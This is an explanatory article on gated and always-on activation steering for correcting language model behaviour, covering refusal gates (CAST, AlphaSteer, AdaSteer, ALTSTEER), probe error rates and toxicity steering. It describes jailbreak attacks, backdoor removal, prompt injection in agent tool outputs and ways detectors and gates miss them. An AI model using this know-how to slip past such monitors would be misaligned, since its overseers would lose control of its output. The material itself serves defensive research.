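# Gated and Always-On Activation Interventions for Correcting Language Model Behavior

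## What activation interventions and gates are

A language model generates text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, picking one, and repeating. When a model behaves badly, its developers usually train it further or add instructions to its prompt. An activation intervention instead changes the numbers that the model computes between reading the prompt and choosing a word. Researchers have used such interventions to make models refuse harmful requests, write less toxic text, admit that they do not know an answer, or stay in the role of an assistant.

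An always-on intervention acts on every input, including the many that need no correction. A gated intervention acts only when a detector, which measures the input or the model's internal state, indicates a problem, so it doesn't correct problems the detector misses.

### How a transformer builds its activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each token. The list then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called the MLP then processes each token on its own. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to the numbers already there, in the arithmetic that Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026),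 in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, set out:

h after layer ℓ = h after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h. In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

Every layer takes the running total as input and adds to it, so a vector an engineer adds at layer 14 becomes part of the input to layer 15 and every layer above. This means one small edit can redirect a whole answer, but it also makes the edit hard to confine to the behavior the engineer wanted to change.

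### Making and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe for an edit starts from contrasting examples. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it for personality traits such as sycophancy. A second language model writes pairs of instructions, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it. The target model answers questions under both, and the researcher records its activations at one layer, averages them within each group, and subtracts:

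v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

The result v is a steering vector. Subtraction cancels only what the two groups share, such as topic and grammar. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, v will partly represent length as well as sycophancy.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. Refusals average (4, 1, 5) and compliant answers average (1, 1, 1), so v = (3, 0, 4). A new prompt produces h = (2, 2, 1), and steering adds a multiple of v to it:

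h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. With α = 0.5 the activation becomes (3.5, 2, 3), which is closer to the refusals. With α = 2 it becomes (8, 2, 9), well past the average refusal, and the layers above receive an input unlike those that produced the vector. A negative α moves the activation toward compliance.

Strength matters as much in real models. Lambert describes a model steered with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, the model gives slightly less ethical advice but stays mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

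Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced one way that steering damages unrelated abilities, through its effect on attention. They studied steering that acts on attention's queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a layer draws on. On ordinary reasoning tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention. Steering moved attention from those tokens to less informative ones, and the shift grew with α. When Luo and colleagues cancelled all of these shifts, performance on the tasks recovered, but most of the steering effect disappeared. At least for this kind of steering, then, some of the damage comes from the same attention shifts that produce the benefit. A vector added directly to the residual stream disturbs queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once, so its side effects are harder to trace.

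### Ablation, and edits in the weights

Steering need not add anything. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets addition beside a second operation, directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along it. In the toy example v has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and r̂ᵀh = 2. Subtracting 2r̂ from (2, 2, 1) leaves (0.8, 2, −0.6), which has no component along v. Ablation has no strength setting to tune, and it barely changes an activation whose component along the direction is small, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

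An engineer can also build ablation permanently into the model's weights. The residual stream is a sum of outputs, so if no part of the model writes along r̂, there is nothing along r̂ to remove. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the matching edit for each weight matrix W that writes to the stream, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, and treats it as mathematically identical in effect to ablating at every layer and every token. An engineer can store a constant αv just as easily, as a term that one layer always adds.

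An edit to the weights is always on. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction in the notation of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, where a change to an activation can depend on the activation, but a change to a weight is a learned constant. The effect of a weight edit still varies with the input, as the effect of ablation does, but the edit can't be switched off in response to a run-time measurement without loading another copy of the model. Its advantage is that it adds no step at run time and needs no detector.

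Kim and colleagues permanently edited a model's weights to remove backdoors, which are unwanted behaviors that an attacker plants during training and sets off with a hidden trigger. Ablating the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful, because that direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusal. Their method therefore edits the weights of layers 12 to 34 while holding four refusal directions fixed. This works, but only because they knew to protect refusal.

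### Gates

A gate puts a multiplier on the edit:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·v

The value g(h) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current activation or some other measurement of the input. When g = 0, the model runs unchanged. When g = 1 for every input, the formula becomes h + αv, so always-on steering is a special case of gated steering, as *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) points out. Designers of gates make four choices.

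The gate can be hard or soft. A hard gate takes only the values 0 and 1; Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced conditional steering in this form in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. A soft gate scales the edit, as in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), where the strength is set by the output of a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations. With α = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the toy activation moves only to (2.6, 2, 1.8). A soft gate avoids the jump from no edit to full edit at the threshold, but it partially edits every borderline input. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains soft gates that set the strength from the current activation at every layer, and its training objective needs an extra term to keep the gates from shrinking to almost zero.

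The detector can be internal or external. An internal detector reads activations the model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. An external one is a separate classifier, often another language model, that reads the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Sending the language model only the 8 percent of cases where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than either detector alone, though with wide error bars. Google uses probes of this kind to trigger safeguards rather than steering edits, but the detection problem is the same.

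A gate can switch steering on or off once per prompt or at every token. A per-prompt gate is simple, but it cannot react to a problem that appears halfway through the answer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, instead give each token an on/off value. They reason that many tokens already agree with the desired behavior, so steering them changes the behavior little but still pushes the activations away from the range the model trained on. These shifts add up over a long answer and make it less fluent.

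Finally, the edit can use the whole vector or selected parts of it. Fereidouni and colleagues multiply v by a mask that keeps some coordinates and zeroes the rest. The mask keeps a coordinate if its values reliably differ between the two sets of examples and its current value is more like those in the unwanted set. In the toy example with α = 0.5, a mask that keeps only the third number changes (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 3), leaving the first number unchanged.

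Real systems mix these options. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first uses a classifier to check whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the method tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response enough. Activation capping builds the threshold into the edit itself by correcting an activation only when it passes a limit along a chosen direction.

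### Misses and false alarms

A detector can be wrong in two ways. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 50 need correction, and a detector that produces these counts:

| | Prompt needs correction | Prompt needs none |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 40 | 95 (false alarms) |
| Detector does not fire | 10 (misses) | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. The false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10 percent. Even at these rates, 95 of the 135 prompts that receive the edit did not need it, because prompts without a problem are much more common. In the same table, always-on steering is a detector that fires on every prompt, so it has no misses and a false alarm rate of 100 percent.

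Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If two prompts that need correction score 0.9 and 0.4, and three that do not score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every positive case scores above every negative one.

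A gate, though, has to run at a particular threshold, and AUROC is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an AI agent whose tools returned text containing hidden hostile instructions. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hostile instruction. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so considers the test too small. For two other detectors, thresholds meant to give a 10 percent false alarm rate gave 18.7 and 20 percent on new data. To set a threshold with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate will stay under 5 percent, a designer needs at least 59 independent examples that require no correction.

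Gao's arithmetic also applies to gates that check at every token. If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6 percent over 5 checks, 40.1 percent over 10 and 64.2 percent over 20. Neighboring tokens have similar activations, so the actual chance will usually be lower. A false alarm on one token triggers the intervention only at that token, whereas a false alarm on a prompt can steer the entire answer.

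### Why a good detector can be a poor edit

The best direction for detecting a behavior is not always a good direction for steering it. Suppose the first number in an activation rises by 1 when the behavior is present and the second is unaffected by it, but both carry the same random fluctuation. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the fluctuation, so its direction is roughly (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which has nothing to do with the behavior. Steering along the mean difference between activations with and without the behavior, (1, 0), would change only the first number.

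Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best detector is also the best steering direction in three models. They built a range of directions running from a good detector to the plain mean difference, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The best detector was not the best steering direction for either truthfulness or sentiment in any of the models. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, but some direction in between steered better than both.

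Other work finds wider gaps. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in a Gemma model that can be used to tell whether an earlier gain or loss was settled, but pushing along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. Reversing the push did not reverse the effect either, which is evidence against the push simply being too weak. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering for the concept of a continent raised the probability of the target by as much as 0.77, while steering for whether a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01.

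Steering can also work when this kind of readout fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 72 combinations of task and model. In ten of them, steering worked even though applying the model's own output step to the intermediate layers could not recover the right answer at any layer. In three others, the readout recovered the answer but steering failed. This readout can miss information that a trained probe would detect, so a probe might have found the answer in some of the ten.

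Activation interventions rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in activation space correspond to concepts and that moving further along a direction means more of the concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed two counterexamples. In the first, a single vector steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. In the second, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these vectors by optimization, so they prove that such behavior is possible but don't show how often mean differences behave this way. Lambert cites work on ten personality vectors in which measured personality changed almost linearly with steering strength for nine of them. Hewitt's first result is still a concern for soft gates, because scaling an edit to 40 percent may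 not produce 40 percent of the correction, and the actual effect is unknown until that strength is tested.

Gates remain an option, but this is a reason to choose the detecting and steering directions separately, which a gated design allows, and to judge the pair by the model's resulting behavior.

### Both designs in one experiment

The choice between always-on and gated interventions depends on how much constant editing harms responses to inputs that needed no correction, and how much of the correction is lost when the gate's detector is wrong. Sadeghi and Becker measured both on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They steered three models toward answering "I don't know", first on every question and then only on questions that a probe flagged. The gain is the rise in abstentions on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure of its answer, and the harm is the rise on questions it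 had answered correctly. All figures are percentage points.

| Model | Gain, always-on | Gain, gated | Cost, always-on | Cost, gated | Gain, weaker always-on edit at the gated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 29 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 25 | 3 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 17 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15 |

In Llama, the gate removed most of the intervention's harm and about a third of its gain. In Gemma, the always-on intervention did little harm, and the gate preserved just one correct answer out of 644. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance that a gate should keep at least 80 percent of the gain with no more than half the harm, and only Qwen's gate met that standard.

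The last column is the fairer comparison because an always-on edit's side effects can be reduced by lowering its strength. The gate still did better than this weaker edit in all three models, by a wide margin in Qwen and by 2 to 4 points in the other two.

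## Refusing harmful requests only when a detector fires

Constant steering toward refusal makes a model refuse almost everything. A vector strong enough to stop it from writing an attack plan also stops it from naming two countries that use the euro, because the edit moves every activation toward refusal, whatever the prompt. Lee and colleagues designed Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) in 2024 so that a model would refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The papers on AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and ALTSTEER, three later designs that also vary the edit with the input, all use CAST as a baseline.

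### How CAST decides when to steer

CAST needs two vectors. The behavior vector v is an ordinary steering vector that pushes the model toward refusal. The condition vector c never enters the residual stream. CAST only compares activations with it, and adds v when the comparison comes out the right way:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The function f compares the similarity to a threshold and outputs 1 or 0, so this is a hard gate.

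Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the behavior vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and followed each with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over the opening words only, so the topic of the instruction largely cancels out. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts covering 45 kinds of harm, matched each with a random Alpaca instruction, and averaged the activations over the whole prompt.

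They then extracted the vectors by principal component analysis instead of subtracting one mean from the other. At each layer, they subtracted the overall mean from all the examples and found the direction along which the examples varied most. If harmful and harmless prompts form two separate clumps, that direction runs from one clump to the other and resembles a mean difference. If the examples vary more in some other way, the direction reflects that variation instead. Lee and colleagues say prompt length might have this effect when the example prompts are long.

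The similarity test measures how much of the activation lies along the condition vector c, but ignores whether it points in the same direction as c or the opposite one. For the activation (2, 2, 1) from the earlier toy example and a c along (0.6, 0, 0.8), the part of the activation along c is (1.2, 0, 1.6), and its similarity to the full activation is 0.67. Reversing c leaves both unchanged. The construction therefore doesn't determine whether harmful prompts will score high or low, and the designer has to find out by experiment. CAST also squashes large entries of the projection before comparing, which changes the values somewhat.

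A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below that threshold. It records every training prompt's similarity to the condition vector at each layer in the first half of the model, then keeps the combination of settings with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that the gate catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, the search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, with the gate firing below the threshold. The gate therefore treats a prompt as harmful when it has almost no similarity to the condition vector. When the gate fires, CAST adds the behavior vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24 with a strength of 1.7, settings that Lee and colleagues found by hand. Because the test comes before the layers it controls, the edit affects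 even the first word of the answer.

These settings do not carry over between models. Useful thresholds for Hermes were between 0 and 0.1, while for Zephyr, a model of similar size, the harmfulness test worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. A threshold with the best F1 in training may also produce more false alarms than a developer would accept in use, because the training set, unlike real traffic, has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

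### What the condition saved and what it cost

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no edit | Harmful: always-on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no edit | Harmless: always-on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
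| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

With the always-on edit, the small Qwen model refused 482 of the 500 harmless instructions. CAST cut that to 11, but it also let through 42 harmful prompts that the model would have refused with the always-on edit. For Hermes, that number was higher, at 66 of 450. A model that refuses nine in ten harmless requests can't be deployed, so CAST is clearly better on these prompts.

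The large Qwen model refused ten more harmful prompts with the gate than without it, which is odd because a gate can only remove the edit from some prompts. Most likely, the edit stopped the model from refusing a few harmful prompts that it would have refused without the edit.

Two features of the test made it easier for the gate to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. First, the training and test prompts were closely related. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on prompts from Sorry-Bench, which also supplied the harmful test prompts, and the harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca. Second, the harmless prompts were plainly harmless, and none of them merely sounded dangerous. The measure of refusal was also loose. Besides using a trained classifier, Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of words and phrases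 such as "sorry", "illegal" or "harm", so an answer that complied but included a warning with one of these words would count as a refusal.

CAST can also enforce narrower rules. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice, using 700 training prompts for each. They joined the conditions with "or", so that a model refuses when a prompt meets any of them. Flipping the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen category, including topics absent from training, such as gambling and malware. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, whose prompts are more similar to those of other categories. Subtracting v removes refusals, but combining rules that subtract v with rules that add it tended to weaken the added refusals.

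### One check per prompt

CAST tests the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST applies the edit to every token of the answer. Otherwise, the model answers unedited.

Checking once per prompt takes little compute and avoids the accumulation of false alarms that Gao calculated for gates that check repeatedly. But CAST, like any per-prompt gate, cannot correct a miss or a false alarm once the answer has begun, even if the first sentence makes the mistake obvious.

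A single check on the prompt is therefore most vulnerable to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusal training. The disguise changes the activations the gate reads. Lee and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which were the starting point for both 2025 designs.

### AlphaSteer: an edit that vanishes on benign prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, removed the threshold. They compute the edit by multiplying the activation by a matrix Δ:

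h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix has to make Δh close to zero for a benign prompt's activation and close to a refusal vector r for a malicious prompt's. Sheng and colleagues built r as the difference between the mean activations of refused and answered harmful prompts.

The first requirement is the null-space constraint. The activations of many benign prompts form the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of directions x along which none of these activations has any component, so xᵀH = 0. An edit that responds only to those directions cannot respond to any of these benign prompts.

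To find the directions, Sheng and colleagues multiply H, which has about 14,000 columns (one for each benign prompt), by its transpose. The result is a square matrix, with 4,096 rows and columns in Llama 3.1 8B. The null space stays the same because if xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then xᵀHHᵀx, the squared length of Hᵀx, is also 0, so Hᵀx = 0. A standard decomposition splits the square matrix into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the benign activations extend along it. The directions with an eigenvalue of zero span the null space. If U is the matrix with these directions as its columns, P = UUᵀ keeps the part of any activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest.

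The edit matrix is then Δ = MP, where M is still to be chosen. P reduces a benign activation to zero before M acts on it, so the edit is zero for any M. Sheng and colleagues choose M by least squares to bring MPh as close as possible to r for 2,000 malicious prompts, with a penalty that keeps the entries of the matrix small. The best M has an exact formula, so the fit took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for training the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

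In the toy example, suppose that benign activations always have 0 as their third number, as in (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The null space is then the third axis. Multiplying a malicious activation (2, 2, 1) by P gives (0, 0, 1), and M turns this into the refusal vector (3, 0, 4). Adding that vector at a strength of 0.5 gives (3.5, 2, 3), the same result as constant steering. The activation (2, 2, 0) does not change, and (2, 2, 0.1) receives a tenth of the edit.

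The method is closer to an ordinary gate than the matrix suggests. Every malicious activation has the same target, r, so the fitted matrix can only ever produce a multiple of r, and the formula reduces to

h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

for a single list of weights w. This is a soft gate driven by a linear probe, with the restriction that the probe may use only directions that benign prompts leave nearly empty. The gate value w·h has no upper limit of 1, and it can go below zero.

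Real activations have some component in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60 percent of the eigenvalues as if they were zero. That percentage acts as a threshold. With it set to 10 percent, Llama 3.1 refused 82 percent of jailbreaks and kept its abilities. With it set to 99 percent, the model refused 99 percent of jailbreaks, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 81 to 33 percent.

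The main test used seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions, none of which appeared in training. Three other tests measured side effects. XSTest has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. AlpacaEval compares a steered model's answers with the original model's, so 50 means no loss. The third test is a set of math problems. All figures are percentages, and the jailbreak column averages the seven attacks.

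| Model | Edit | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 49 | 92 | 50 | 81 |
| | constant r | 100 | 4 | 10 | 65 |
| | CAST | 83 | 90 | 31 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 93 | 91 | 48 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 21 | 97 | 50 | 96 |
| | constant r | 100 | 72 | 5 | 1 |
| | CAST | 67 | 94 | 27 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 48 | 95 |
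| Gemma 2 9B | none | 25 | 82 | 50 | 79 |
| | constant r | 99 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| | CAST | 73 | 76 | 25 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 49 | 79 |

AlphaSteer produced nearly as many jailbreak refusals as the constant vector and caused almost none of the damage. When Sheng and colleagues lowered the constant vector's strength, both the damage and the jailbreak refusals fell. They found the same trade-off in two gentler always-on methods. One of these, Surgical, removes the part of the refusal vector associated with false refusals, then adds the rest on every prompt. With Surgical, Llama refused 83 percent of jailbreaks and answered 62 percent of the XSTest questions.

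CAST scored zero on math in the table. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the similarity scores for Llama, most math problems fell on the side of the threshold where the gate fires. The gate had learned to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and math problems are neither. It did much better on XSTest, even though those questions look far more suspicious to a human reader, which suggests that intuition about which prompts are borderline is a poor guide to where a detector will raise false alarms.

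AlphaSteer has a similar weakness, because its null-space constraint protects only the kinds of activation that the benign examples cover. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of about 14,000, the Llama model answered 58 percent of XSTest questions instead of 91 percent, though it refused jailbreaks no less often. Sheng and colleagues had included 900 math problems in the benign prompts, which gave AlphaSteer an obvious advantage over a gate that had none. But removing them made little difference to GSM8K accuracy, which stayed at 84 percent in Llama and fell from 95 to 91 percent in Qwen. The other benign prompts evidently covered most of the directions that math uses.

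A soft gate that applies four fifths of an edit could provide almost none of its benefit against attacks like FlipAttack, which hides a request by reversing characters or words. Against one variant of FlipAttack, AlphaSteer on Llama stopped 99 percent of the attacks at a strength of 0.5, 49 percent at 0.45, 2 percent at 0.4 and none at 0.3.

### AdaSteer: two strengths instead of a switch

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, keep fixed vectors and let their strengths depend on the prompt:

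h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The vector v₁ pushes toward refusal and v₂ toward compliance. To set the two strengths, AdaSteer measures where the activation lies along two directions. The rejection direction is the mean activation of harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean for harmful prompts that it answered. Both groups are harmful, so the difference mostly reflects the decision to refuse. The harmfulness direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answered to benign prompts that it answered. Here the decision is the same and the content differs. (Despite the name, a higher value means a safer prompt.)

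To set the refusal strength λ₁, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that a model had answered and raised λ₁ until the model refused. Prompts that started further from refusal needed a larger λ₁, and the relation was roughly linear. They therefore fitted λ₁ as a linear function of starting position, with upper and lower limits so that extreme prompts do not produce gibberish. They fitted λ₂ in the same way from benign prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and adjusted both lines on a validation set that included four popular jailbreak prompts. The method needed only a few harmful prompts that the model had answered: 15 for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma.

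Zhao and colleagues build v₂ by projecting the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, so at any layer both of AdaSteer's edits lie on one line, and together they push the activation forward or backward along it. The harmfulness direction matters mainly as a detector. Their ablation is consistent with this reading, since replacing v₂ with a reversed copy of v₁ left Llama's jailbreak refusals at 92 percent and lowered its AlpacaEval score only from 50 to 47.

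Unlike CAST, AdaSteer also steers the model on benign prompts and relies on the refusal and compliance pushes to cancel. GCG is an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama, the average refusal strength was nearly the same for ordinary AlpacaEval prompts (0.09) and GCG prompts (0.08), but the average compliance strength was 0.22 for the ordinary prompts and 0.01 for the attacks. Without the compliance vector v₂, Llama answered 74 percent of safe questions that sound dangerous, compared with 98 percent for the full method.

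Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer with two always-on methods, Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote. Jailbreak Antidote adjusts a selected part of the activation by a fixed amount. Each cell below gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused, the percentage of safe but dangerous-sounding questions answered, and the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Model | No edit | Jailbreak Antidote | Surgical | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
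| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 / 94 / 50 | 77 / 91 / 46 | 76 / 82 / 47 | 92 / 98 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 / 95 / 50 | 70 / 93 / 43 | 40 / 95 / 48 | 92 / 91 / 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 / 86 / 50 | 42 / 83 / 47 | 79 / 90 / 39 | 86 / 93 / 48 |

AdaSteer stopped the most jailbreaks in every model. In Llama and Gemma, it also answered more safe questions than the unedited model did, which a detector that only adds refusals cannot do. In Qwen, the share of safe questions answered fell by four points.

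This comparison also included CAST, whose results show why baseline figures should be read with caution. ReNeLLM is an attack that disguises a harmful request as a routine task, such as editing a table. On Qwen2.5 7B, CAST refused 1 percent of these attacks in Zhao and colleagues' test and 100 percent in Sheng and colleagues' test. The unedited model refused 3 and 4 percent respectively, so the two sets of prompts were about equally hard. The two tests probably used different training examples and thresholds for CAST's gate, and a gate's performance depends heavily on these choices.

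### ALTSTEER and the choice between misses and false alarms

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) retested several of these designs on benign tasks. CAST again failed at math, with GSM8K accuracy of 0.4 percent in Llama 3.1 and 1.1 percent in Qwen2.5, so the failure that Sheng and colleagues found was not specific to their setup. AdaSteer kept accuracy at 72 percent in Llama, close to the unedited model's 75, but lowered it from 83 percent to 7 in Qwen. Zhao and colleagues had not tested math, but they had noticed that the harmfulness direction hardly separated jailbreaks from benign prompts in Qwen. Without that separation, the push toward compliance may not cancel the push toward refusal.

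SafeSwitch, a 2025 design, uses a trained probe to turn on a refusal edit when the probe predicts unsafe output. It left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged, and it raised Llama's refusals on BeaverTails, a set of unsafe prompts, from 75 to 89 percent. But it also made both Llama and Qwen refuse more of the questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless. Llama answered 79 percent of them, down from 94, and Qwen answered 74 percent, down from 97. CAST's false alarms were instead on prompts that do not sound dangerous.

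ALTSTEER's own gate uses the refusal direction instead of a harmfulness direction. At every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and that layer's refusal vector, and it fires if the average across layers is above zero. A threshold of zero needs no tuning, and it gave the best accuracy of the five values Kwon and colleagues tried. In Qwen, raising the threshold to 0.2 cut the share of harmful prompts the gate caught from 81 percent to 1 percent.

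The edit also differs from the others because it aims to make refusals more useful. As the answer grows, the edit weakens a vector that pushes the model toward refusing and strengthens a second one that pushes it toward explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, the share of Llama's answers that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 13 to 79 percent. But some alternatives gave away harmful details, and across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of answers with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2 to 13 percent. Kwon and colleagues also tried asking the model to rewrite any bare refusal. This did better on AdvBench, at 90 percent, but needed an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt.

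They compared three versions of the gate: one that reads only the layer where the edit acts, one that reads only the last layer, and one that averages all layers. The miss and false alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Gate reads | Misses (% of harmful prompts) | False alarms (% of benign prompts) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | one layer | 10 | 20 | 84 |
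| | last layer | 11 | 9 | 90 |
| | all layers | 24 | 2 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one layer | 0 | 100 | 39 |
| | last layer | 15 | 2 | 93 |
| | all layers | 19 | 0.6 | 92 |

The single-layer gate in Qwen fired on every prompt, so it was equivalent to constant steering. The last-layer gate was slightly more accurate than the others in both models. Kwon and colleagues chose the average over all layers, even though it misses about twice as many harmful prompts in Llama. They gave more weight to avoiding false alarms because a deployed gate acts on all traffic, most of which is benign.

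False positives matter more when harmful requests are rarer than in the test set, where 39 percent of prompts were harmful. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the last-layer gate in Llama would miss 11 of them and wrongly steer about 880 benign requests, while the all-layer gate would miss 24 and wrongly steer about 210. For each additional harmful request it missed, the all-layer gate would spare more than 50 benign requests from unnecessary steering.

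The gate measures how close the model already is to refusing, so the harmful prompts it misses are probably the ones the model is about to answer. ALTSTEER did not raise Llama's refusal rate on any of the four sets of harmful prompts, and the rate fell by about a percentage point on three of them.

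## Reducing toxic text with constant and per-token steering

When a prompt contains abuse, a language model often continues in the same tone. Correcting this differs from refusing harmful requests because the model should keep writing, and the toxic part may be only a few words of a long answer. A gate that checks the prompt once can't single out those words, so several groups have built gates that check every token. Most of these gates work with an existing edit, so researchers can run the same edit with and without a gate. This makes toxicity the most direct test of gated against constant steering.

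### How DSAS scales an edit at each token

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando and colleagues add a soft gate to an existing edit. Their method, DSAS, starts from three small sets of sentences. The source set shows the behavior to remove, the target set the behavior to encourage, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, they took 32 sentences per set from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text with toxicity scores. They compute the edit from the source and target sets and train the gate on the source and control sets.

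The same set of texts can serve as both target and control when the target is as broad as "any polite text". A narrow target, such as a list of refusals, needs a separate control set, because a gate trained only to distinguish toxic sentences from refusals would have no basis for classifying unrelated text like a recipe.

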